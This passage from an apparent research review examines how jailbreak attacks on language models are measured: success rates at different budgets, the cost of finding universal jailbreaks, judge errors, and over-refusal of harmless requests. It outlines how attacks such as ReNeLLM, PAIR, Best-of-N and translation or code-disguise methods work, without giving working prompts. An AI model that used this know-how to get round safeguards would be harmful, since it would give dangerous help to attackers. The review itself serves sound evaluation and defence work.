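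The next table shows the average ASR of five of the attacks over five target models, on the requests from JailbreakBench.

| Target calls | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
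| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

PAIR beats Rainbow Teaming at 5 calls but trails it by almost 23 points at 100 calls. Small gaps are less reliable, since He and colleagues found overlapping margins of error for some attacks. But the curves kept their general shape when they repeatedly resampled the requests.

Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger reversal on the open model Vicuna. An attack that rewrites requests led DeepInception, which wraps each request in a fictional scene, by 32 points when the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 replies and DeepInception got one. When both could draw five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. Giving both attacks five replies also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

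Tests with few calls are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed with many more. Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* explains that the success rate at high call counts depends on the requests that the model almost always handles safely. A test with ten calls contains little information about those requests.

### What target calls leave out

ReNeLLM does much of its work before it contacts the target, which makes it look by far the most efficient attack in the table. It rewrites a request, checks that the new version still counts as harmful, and tries again if the check fails. To reach an ASR of 60% on the small Llama model, it needed one target call and an average of 17.46 attacker calls. PAIR needed a limit of 13 target calls but averaged only 7.14 attacker calls. ReNeLLM suits an attacker who fears a ban, and PAIR may suit one who has many accounts but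 little computing power.

Calls to different attacker models aren't equal units either. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models and found that success drops sharply when the target is more capable than the attacker. Even attacker models of similar size can differ. When He and colleagues replaced one seven-billion-parameter attacker with another, the average success rate of the AutoDAN attack rose from 27.7% to 49.0%. A benchmark that reports attacker calls therefore also has to name the attacker model.

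Neither count includes human work. A single template from a collection called CodeAttack succeeded on 62% of requests against the small Llama model with one target call and no attacker calls, but someone had to invent that template, which may have taken an afternoon or a month. He et al. acknowledge that their protocol leaves out this work, as well as tokens and prices.

Some target calls are more likely to be flagged than others, so benchmarks should count flagged calls separately, as Debenedetti and colleagues recommend for image attacks. The share of calls that are flagged can vary widely, even between versions of the same attack. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, He and colleagues tested ReCode, an attack they designed to save both target and attacker calls, with and without a step that disguises the request as code. The service marked 40.4% of the 1,580 calls as filtered with the disguise, and 15.1%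 of the 1,198 calls without it.

That is 1.3 times as many calls but about 3.5 times as many filtered ones (roughly 640 compared with 180). Either number of filtered calls might be too many for a real attacker. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred bad queries are enough to alert a defender.

### Attacks prepared elsewhere

Effort is especially hard to count for transfer attacks because the attacker does most of the work on a model other than the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues used gradient search on one open model to prepare prompts, then sent them to Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. The prompts succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The success rate rose over the first few search steps and then levelled off, so a longer search on the first model would probably not have helped much.

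Ehghaghi and colleagues describe this as a way for attackers to save computation. The amount saved depends on the model used for preparation, which the paper reports inconsistently. The model has eight billion parameters in the description of the experiment but 0.5 billion in the results. By the formula, ten steps of gradient search take about 2,100 TFLOPs on the larger model and 131 on the smaller one.

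The cost also depends on how often the attacker can reuse the result. If preparation costs P and the finished prompt serves n requests, then

cost per request = P/n + u

where u is the cost of using it once. Suppose preparation takes 2,100 TFLOPs and each reply from the target takes 4. An attacker with one request pays 2,104 TFLOPs. If the same prompt can serve 500 requests, the cost falls to about 8 TFLOPs each. At a success rate of 15%, that is about 55 TFLOPs per success. In target calls, the price is one call per request whether the prompt serves one request or 500.

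Published jailbreaks are the extreme case. Boreiko and colleagues point out that an attack which looks up ready-made prompts in a table uses no FLOPs, and that this figure leaves out the effort of creating the prompts. Zero is the right count for someone who copies a prompt from a website, but not for a comparison of search methods, because one method's preparation would be left out while the others' was counted.

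### What to report when no unit is enough

Ehghaghi and colleagues defend FLOPs partly because they don't depend on the hardware, and because a conversion factor turns them into energy, running time or dollars. The conversion works when the attacker runs every model on the same machines, but fails when the attacker owns a GPU and pays a company for each reply from the target, because the attacker's own computation and the target's then have different prices.

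The main unit should therefore depend on the threat model. Target calls suit an outsider who attacks a commercial service, passes suit white-box attacks on a single classifier, and FLOPs suit an attacker who has downloaded all the models. A benchmark should always report success rates at several budgets. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) does this for 5, 10, 20 and 40 target calls. Its attack success rate against Claude Haiku 5.5 was 14% with 5 calls and 31% with 40.

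Alongside the curve, a benchmark should publish the separate counts behind it:

- target calls, with filtered or flagged ones listed separately
- calls to each attacker model and to any judge that the attack uses, with the models' names and the number of tokens
- forward and backward passes, for attacks that use gradients
- the cost of preparation, and how many requests it served
- hours of human work, with a note if the attack relies on templates that other people wrote

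From these counts, a reader can calculate FLOPs for models of known size, or the dollar price of a successful jailbreak at current rates. A reader can't recover the counts from a total in FLOPs or dollars alone. Calls to a judge that only scores the results count as the tester's effort, not the attacker's.

The counts may not show which attack takes less effort. One attack clearly takes less effort than another only if it reaches the same ASR with less of at least one resource and no more of any other. ReNeLLM and PAIR each use less of one resource but more of another, so a benchmark that ranks them has to state the relative weights it assumes for target calls and attacker calls.

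## How large should the attacker's budget be?

Nasr and colleagues argue that a test of a defence shouldn't limit the attacker's computation, because the aim is to find out whether the defence works, not how hard it is to break. A small budget can make a weak defence look strong. They accept that some systems are secure only because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can deliver, but they wouldn't count a defence as secure if a cluster of GPUs could beat it in 24 hours. At $3 an hour per GPU, running eight GPUs for a day would cost $576.

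The opposing view is that security has always been a matter of cost, and that a defender wins by raising the attacker's costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* starts from the premise that every leading model "has a price to break" and asks whether that price is high enough. Even a modest barrier can help, because an attacker may give up or get caught before getting through. For example, in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave suggests that providers require a minimum deposit, because resellers make banned accounts cheap to replace. A deposit wouldn't stop an attacker with enough money, but it would make each ban more expensive for them.

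An unrestricted test shows whether a determined attacker can find a weakness in the defence, while the price of the attack shows who could afford to exploit it. A paper shouldn't call a defence robust if a $576 search breaks it, but that defence might still stop a casual attacker, which may be all a company needs.

Increasing the resources an attack requires works best when attackers have to spend them every time. An account ban forces them to do so, but a reusable jailbreak takes fewer resources per user as more people share it.

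In practice, even an "unrestricted" test stops when the testers run out of time or money, so they have to report how much of each they used, whichever position they take.

### How success grows with attempts

If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 90, this is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. A model that complies with only 1% of attempts looks safe when tested once per request, but most attackers who tried 90 times would succeed.

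The formula fails when some requests are easier than others. The three models below all have an average success rate of 1% on a single attempt:

| Chance of success per attempt | Requests broken after 90 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 60% |
| 2% for half the requests, zero for the rest | 42% |
| 100% for one request in a hundred, zero for the rest | 1% |

The average single-attempt success rate can't distinguish these models, so a benchmark has to make repeated attempts on each request and record the results for each request separately.

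Independence also fails if the attempts are copies of one another. A model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt will refuse all 90 attempts if it refuses the first. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct replies to each request, dividing by the number of attempts and reporting the median. The median was between 0.97 and 1.00 in its main experiments, so for a typical request nearly every attempt produced a new reply.

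An attacker who learns from refusals can do better than the formula predicts, and one whose account the provider suspends will do worse.

### Forecasts from Best-of-N

The best-known measurements of this growth come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The attack makes random changes to the letters of a request and keeps sending new versions, up to N, until one works. Hughes, Price and colleagues tested it on 159 requests from HarmBench. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.6% for a single plain request, 41% with N = 100 and 78% with N = 10,000. Against GPT-4o, a run with N = 100 cost $9 and had an ASR of 50%.

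If all requests had been equally difficult, an attack that broke 41% of them in 100 attempts would have broken more than 99% in 1,000. The real curve rose much more slowly. Hughes and colleagues fitted it with a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants for each model. Every tenfold increase in N multiplies −log(ASR) by the same factor, which is about 0.53 based on the two Claude results. The formula then gives an ASR of about 62% for 1,000 attempts and 88% for 100,000.

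A formula that reliably predicted the attack success rate (ASR) at large budgets from a smaller number of attempts would save testers a lot of money. Hughes and colleagues fitted theirs to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the ASR at 10,000 for text requests with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. However, the predictions were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR, so a safety forecast based on them would understate the risk.

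*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law. Averaging over requests with different chances of success produces similar curves, and a small set of requests can distort them at large N. With 159 requests, each one accounts for 0.6 points of ASR, so the top of the curve depends on a few difficult requests. The evidence therefore supports forecasting to ten times the largest N tested, but not to a thousand times.

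The choice of attack can matter more than the number of attempts. With 500 attempts per request, randomly altered text requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as unaltered ones sent repeatedly. Adding a prefix from another jailbreak method cut the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274. Testing only the original attack with 274 attempts would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do with that many attempts.

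### Computation on both sides

Defenders can use more computation too. Howe et al. compared the two sides' computation using language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam. They trained models on attacked text for varying lengths of time, then measured how much computation an attack needed to reach a given success rate.

When both sides doubled their computation, the attacker benefited more at every model size studied. Suppose, for example, that the defender must quadruple its training computation to double the computation an attack needs. The defender can still make attacks require more computation, but it has to increase its own by a larger factor.

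The attacker's advantage shrank as adversarially trained models grew, and Howe et al. suggest that defenders of large enough models could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. Without adversarial training, increasing a model's size did not reliably make it more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters, but on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

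These results compare how fast compute grows, not total compute. A defender trains once, while the attacker in this study had to run a new search for each piece of text, so someone with thousands of texts to disguise could use more compute in total than the defender. The results also provide little direct evidence about chatbots with several layers of filters.

Gleave, a co-author of the study, expected for most of a decade that attackers would keep the advantage. He now thinks defenders can win on one problem, stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over a long conversation. A jailbreak has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of tokens without any monitor detecting it, whereas an image attack only has to flip a label.

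### Pricing a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard puts the cost position into practice. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and adapted them because providers tend to block the exact wording of circulating prompts. Of these techniques, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, and the others add to the request, disguise it or follow up on the model's reply.

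The team tested 1,500 of more than 100 million possible combinations. A program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced attacker designed the other 500. The test has 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. A combination counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

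The team screened the combinations in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. Try 8 requests, and continue if at least 4 work.
2. Try 24 different requests, and continue if at least half work.
3. Try all 72 requests in the domain, and accept the combination if at least 75% work.

The first stage takes 60,000 tests per model, compared with 540,000 to try every combination on every request. It should also miss few good candidates, since a combination that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight.

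The results are from tests in June and July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Skill made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 6% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with roughly 75% of the expert's. For Gemini, the share rose from under 2% to 46%. But the expert's combinations did well in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weak points more effectively. A low-budget random search may therefore be enough to show a developer where to improve a model, even though it greatly understates what a skilled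 attacker could do.

FAR.AI uses the same attacks to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must not reliably give dangerous help in response to any known or easily found version of these jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues argue that every developer could meet it with defences that competitors already use. They treat failure as proof that a model's security is behind the state of the art, but don't consider passing enough to show that a model is secure.

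### The price formula

The figures of $58 and $278 are simple averages, found by dividing the amount spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and has to check that it is reliable. Appendix B of the report therefore gives a more elaborate formula:

price = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × V/W × R

- **c** is the average cost of one attempt.
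- **s** is the average chance that a candidate passes a quick screen of 8 attempts.
- **V** is the number of candidates.
- **W** is the expected number of candidates that would pass both the screen and a full test of 103 attempts.
- **R** is a correction for candidates that are nearly the same.

The full test has 103 attempts because that is enough to tell a candidate that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with reasonable error rates.

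Suppose each attempt costs $0.10 and 10% of 1,000 candidates pass the screen. The attacker then averages 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate. If W is 25, the attacker tries about 40 candidates before finding a universal jailbreak. If R is 1.5, the price is $0.10 × 17.5 × 40 × 1.5 = $105. An attacker who gave every candidate the full test would pay about $618.

The correction R seems to make the formula overstate the attacker's effort. Timm and colleagues reason that ten variations on one idea expose a model less than ten separate ideas do, which is a good reason to report the number of distinct weaknesses. But an attacker who tries candidates in random order will, on average, find one of ten near-duplicates just as quickly as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks.

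For an attacker who screens candidates, the formula gives prices of $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini in the four domains other than biology. In biology, none of the candidates priced for either model was universal. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is therefore wrong to say that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. It also prices a cyber jailbreak for Grok at $24, whereas the formula gives $206. Neither figure includes the work of building the toolkit, and FAR.AI warns that they are not market prices.

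The lower bound of about $14,000 needs more caution. If no candidate succeeds, W would be close to zero and the price close to infinity, so the formula sets W to 3. The reported result is $14,200 for every model and domain with no universal jailbreak, whether or not the attacker screens candidates first. This is odd because screening should save a lot of money when nearly every candidate fails. Under the printed formula, an attacker who dropped almost all candidates after 8 attempts would pay around 8/103 as much, or $1,100.

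The published bound therefore looks like the price of giving every candidate the full test. On that basis, a jailbreak for Grok costs between $719 and $954 outside biology, and one for the two strongest models costs at least 15 to 20 times as much, rather than the "over a hundredfold" that FAR.AI reports. The ranking stays the same, and Timm and colleagues also found that changing the formula's settings altered the prices but not the ranking.

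### What zero successes in 1,000 trials establishes

Setting W to 3 comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut. If n independent trials produce no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3/n. Suppose a fraction p of all random combinations are universal jailbreaks for a model. The chance that 1,000 random picks miss all of them is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. If all 1,000 picks fail, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 0.3%.

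Under that 0.3% limit, up to 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could still be jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures can't lower the limit, because the expert didn't choose combinations at random. The automated judges also missed 23.6% of the replies that human reviewers counted as successful jailbreaks. At that rate, a combination that really worked on 75% of requests would score below 60% and fail the final stage.

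The limit also applies only to the kinds of attack in the pool. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search against the live model because they considered them too expensive to run across so many requests, but they say these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. The omission therefore matters most for the two models with no universal jailbreaks.

Other tests suggest how much an adaptive attacker could raise the attack success rate (ASR). Cisco's *proprietary problems* compared single messages with iterative attacks over several turns on 15 models. With the iterative attacks, the ASR rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. It fell for three Amazon models, so testers need to run both kinds of attack.

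Claude Fable 5 had been jailbroken shortly before FAR.AI's tests. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted access to the model in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions after Anthropic dealt with the problem. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

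Newer models have come out since July. Gray Swan reported in November 2026 that attacks seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra in one attempt, and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon. These figures can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, because a break on one attempt isn't the same as a reusable jailbreak. But even the lower rate isn't negligible, since 50 attempts would break GPT-6.2 Astra about half the time if they were independent and equally likely to work.

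### Expert hours

For the most robust models, skilled labour may be a bigger expense than computation. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) measures robustness by how long the institute's team takes to find a universal jailbreak. The team has broken every model it has tried. One model took about 10 minutes, because it was vulnerable to a public attack the team already knew. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

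The time also varied within a single model. Unlocking help with biological weapons took about five hours, compared with about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Davies attributes such differences to the effort companies put into particular safeguards, and says more capable models are only slightly more robust.

Counting expert hours accounts for the adaptation that FAR.AI's test leaves out, and those hours can be a large part of an attacker's costs. At $100 an hour, seven hours of work would cost $700, more than twice the $278 that FAR.AI spent for each jailbreak it found on Gemini.

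Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". Another team might take half or twice as long to break the same model. The institute's own attackers also keep developing better methods, so a model that takes them seven hours today may be more robust than one that took them seven hours a year ago. To separate improvements in attack methods from changes in robustness, benchmark designers could have the same team attack an older model again, though people who remember how they broke it would have an unfair advantage.

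### Matching the budget to the attacker

If the right budget depends on which attackers a safeguard is meant to stop, companies need a common way to describe those attackers. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* sketches one that would combine the results of several evaluations into "safeguard levels", to help judge whether a product is adequately protected against different threat actors.

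The report also makes seven recommendations, including that companies should use shared benchmarks, break the results down by type of biological risk and report how often they block harmless requests. Companies should also state how easily people can get around the safeguards and how capable the model is once they do, because a $100 jailbreak matters much less if the jailbroken model gives poor advice.

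GovAI wants these results for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. The requirements should become stricter as the model becomes more useful for biological misuse, and companies should reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge. Vetted scientists could get access with fewer restrictions, subject to extra oversight. A price measured for the public version would then be a poor guide to the price for the version those scientists use.

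The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a related scheme for rating individual jailbreaks by what capabilities they give the attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

The attacker's budget should depend on the claim being tested. To test whether a new defence works, researchers should spend as much as they can on attacks fitted to it, and continue until they can show that the success rate has stopped rising. To test whether a product stops casual misuse, a few dozen attempts with public methods may be enough. Testing whether it stops a well-funded group takes at least several weeks of expert work, including searching for attacks against the live product.

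## When does an attack count as successful?

A person or a program has to decide which attacks worked. For an image classifier, a program can check the label and the size of the change to the image. For an agent, a program can often check whether a file has changed or money has moved, as AgentDojo does. In both cases, the testers can define success before the attack.

If an attack asks a model for harmful text, such as a phishing email, the reply could be anything from a convincing fake to a useless sketch with a warning attached. Deciding whether it is harmful enough to count as a success takes judgment. People can make that judgment, but an attack may produce thousands of replies, so most benchmarks use an automated judge.

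### Keywords, classifiers and rubrics

The simplest way to judge an attack is keyword matching, which counts a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I cannot help with that". It takes almost no compute, but it doesn't check whether the reply contains anything harmful.

A classifier such as HarmBench's judge is trained on replies labelled harmful or harmless. It takes the content into account but may do badly on replies unlike its training examples.

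In rubric scoring, a general-purpose language model follows written marking instructions. A widely used rubric comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, who wanted to measure how much a reply would help the attacker. The model decides whether the reply refuses, then marks how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. StrongREJECT converts these two marks to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. The score is then

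score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model answers the phishing request with a detailed email that few people would believe. The model doesn't refuse, and its reply gets 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing. Rescaling these marks gives 0.75 and 0.25, which average 0.5. Several later studies count only scores above 0.5 as successes, so this reply would narrowly fail. A tester who divided the marks by 5 instead would get an average of 0.6 and count the reply as a success.

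Souly and colleagues show a reply in which the model enthusiastically agrees to help but only returns the question cut into pieces. Two older judges scored the reply as fully jailbroken, but StrongREJECT gave it zero.

They also compared nine automated judges with people on 1,361 replies, using the median of five human ratings for each reply. The table shows six of the judges. The last column compares each judge's ranking of the jailbreak methods with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and a negative number means the order tends to be reversed.

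| Judge | Average score minus human score | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with older instructions | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT's rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT's small trained version | −0.02 | 0.90 |

Keyword matching produced misleading rankings of attacks. The test suited StrongREJECT because the same team designed both, but HarmBench's classifier did almost as well.

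### The same attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the results with a judge of each kind. The rubric judge was Qwen3-30B, given StrongREJECT's instructions. The table gives average attack success rates (ASRs) for four of the attacks.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
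| PAIR, rewriting by a second model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception, fictional scenes | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP, persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation attack puts each request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translates the replies back into English. It ranked first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. Of 50 final replies that the researchers read from one model, 31 only translated the request. Keyword matching counts these replies as successes because they contain no refusal. One paper claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 on 43% of them. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, most of the replies were empty or incoherent.

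None of the three judges was consistently the strictest. The classifier rejected every DeepInception reply, while the rubric judge accepted more than a third. Their disagreement doesn't show which judge was right. Nobody had checked the verdicts of Qwen3-30B, which also helped prepare the PAP and PAIR attacks, against independent human labels.

Changing the judge can change how attacks and models rank, because the gap between two judges' attack success rates can vary across both. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) compared judges on 5,269,564 replies from 25 models under ten attacks. StrongREJECT's small judge consistently gave lower success rates than HarmBench's, but the gap varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. It differed even among four models built from the same original. Newer judges still disagree, and *MultiBreak*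 (2026) reports a difference of about 30% between two recent ones on each of two models.

### Harm that judges miss

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four judges on 100 replies, half of them harmful. WildGuard, the most accurate, missed 2% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless ones. HarmBench's judge missed 12% and wrongly flagged 22%.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite the replies as stories while keeping their meaning. Human verdicts stayed the same, but HarmBench's judge now missed 36% of the harmful replies. When the researchers instead put harmless text before and after each reply, WildGuard missed every harmful one. The test was so small that each harmful reply counts for 2 percentage points, but both effects are far larger than that.

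An attacker who only wants forbidden help has no reason to fool the benchmark's judge, but a defence could fool it by accident if it made the model tell stories or pad its answers. The measured ASR would then fall even though the model still gave harmful help.

Small judges can also miss successful jailbreaks. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that every judge it tested with seven to nine billion parameters reported too few. On one collection of replies, these judges found none, although larger judges and people found a substantial number. Fictional and past-tense requests led the small judges to classify the replies as evasive. A judge that misses jailbreaks could still agree well with people overall if most replies in the test were refusals.

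### Harm that isn't there

*A Coin Flip for Safety* checked for the opposite mistake, harmless replies judged harmful. It ran five attacks on four open models and collected 6,642 human labels, 2,370 from its authors and 4,272 from hired labellers, all for replies that StrongREJECT's small judge had flagged as harmful. Only 1,437 of the labels (22%) agreed with the judge. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) Labellers could count a reply as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work, so the low agreement can't be the result of requiring working instructions.

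Four other judges then rated 2,746 of the replies, half of which were harmful. Their average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures), while guessing would get 50%. Taking a consensus didn't solve the problem, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

This doesn't mean that judges are guessing on every reply, because the sample left out everything that StrongREJECT had passed as safe, including the plain refusals that are easy to judge. For example, a judge that classifies 9,000 plain refusals correctly but only half of 1,000 doubtful replies is 95% accurate. But an ASR counts the replies that a judge flags, so mistakes on doubtful replies can distort it badly. The audit also can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed.

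### How a larger budget multiplies mistakes

Most attacks with many attempts count a request as broken if the judge flags any of the replies. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one mistake in K harmless replies is

1 − (1 − f)^K

This is the formula for how success grows with attempts, applied to the judge's errors. The table shows the resulting ASR for a model that never produces a harmful reply.

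| Replies per request | Judge wrongly flags 1% | Judge wrongly flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

With 100 attempts per request, a judge that mistakes 1% of harmless replies for harmful ones would make a perfectly safe model look broken on most requests, if its errors were independent. In practice, the number of requests wrongly counted as broken probably rises more slowly with the number of attempts, since a judge is likely to misread replies to some requests repeatedly and others hardly ever.

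Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 and sampled 100 replies to each. The attack success rate was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric. One of the researchers read the replies and judged the rate to be about 42%, without using formal criteria. So the model seemed to give harmful replies if asked often enough, but more than half of the successes counted by keyword matching were probably false.

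Judge errors affect some attacks more than others. Best-of-N makes thousands of attempts per request, so the judge has many chances to wrongly count one as a success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's scores to guide its search, so it can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Human ratings of harm did not clearly rise as the attacks progressed.

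The audit recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged reply has a 22% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten is harmful is 92%. A person can then check the replies.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates can be compared if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and each rate measures its quantity accurately ("measurement validity").

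Comparing one attempt with 392 breaks the first condition, as does comparing a jailbreak that gets many attempts with a plain request that gets one. Chouldechova and colleagues tried 160 plain requests 50 times each on a Llama 2 model at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage may have come from repeated attempts.

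Different definitions of success also violate the first condition. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts willingness to help as success, while StrongREJECT also requires the help to be specific and convincing. Nguyen and colleagues point out that one definition may not suit every harm. For example, an abusive message is harmful in itself, while instructions for a weapon must be correct to cause harm.

A judge can break the second condition even if it is equally accurate on both models. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge flags (its true positive rate), and FPR the share of harmless replies that it flags (its false positive rate). For one attempt per request, the expected result is

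measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models, each with a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful replies and 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second model. The second model looks less safe only because the judge flags its replies more readily.

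Beyer and colleagues found a comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which an automated judge's errors seem to have exaggerated the difference in robustness. According to the judge, o1 resisted 87.5% of the attacks and Claude 78.9%. If the models were equally robust, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. According to human labels, the figures were 92% and 90%, a difference well within the range of chance. The judge had underestimated both models' safety, but Claude's more. The original study also had larger internal tests, and Beyer and colleagues consider its overall findings sound.

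These conditions matter much less when testers only want to prove that a weakness exists, because one harmful reply that a person has checked is enough.

### Measuring more than the success rate

Even an accurate ASR can hide a lot. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys evaluated attacks by success rate alone. Their own framework, Security Cube, adds these measures for attacks:

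- **Stability:** whether repeated runs of the attack give the same result
- **Transferability:** whether prompts prepared on one model work on another, and whether the attack's success is spread across many models
- **Depth of disruption:** how far apart successful and failed prompts are in the model's internal representations
- **Overhead:** the tokens and time that the attack uses

An average ASR can hide large differences between models, so a company choosing a model would need to see the separate results. The LLM-Adaptive attack averaged about 58% across ten models, but it succeeded at least 91% of the time on six of them and at most 5% of the time on the other four. ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack, had a similar average of 61%, with rates ranging from 25% to 79.5%.

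The stability measure is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues made ten prompts for each of 12 questions and reported a standard deviation for each question. The values match those of ten yes-or-no results, whose standard deviation is zero whether the attack always works or never does, so stability means little without the ASR. Depth of disruption may help researchers build detectors, but measuring it requires access to the model's internals, and it doesn't measure harm.

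For defences, the framework records the relative fall in ASR, the effect on ordinary tasks, and the extra tokens, time and memory used. For judges, it records their cost, their consistency with other judges and people, and the difference between the automated and human success rates. That difference can hide mistakes, because the two rates are identical if a judge wrongly flags ten replies and misses ten others.

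### Usefulness with and without a jailbreak

A model that refuses every question, or answers each one with vague, harmless text, has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so a benchmark also has to measure how a defence affects ordinary users. Xu and colleagues found that most of the defences they tested had little effect on performance on maths and logic questions. But a safety filter is unlikely to block a maths question, so this test can miss the most likely damage, which is the refusal of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

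Beyer and colleagues recommend testing models with harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon so that it pops. One reply to each request is enough, so this takes far less computation than most jailbreak tests, and there is little reason to use a small sample. On XSTest, a common set of 250 such requests, they estimate from a published chart that o1 handled 232 correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 222. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about 12% of the time.

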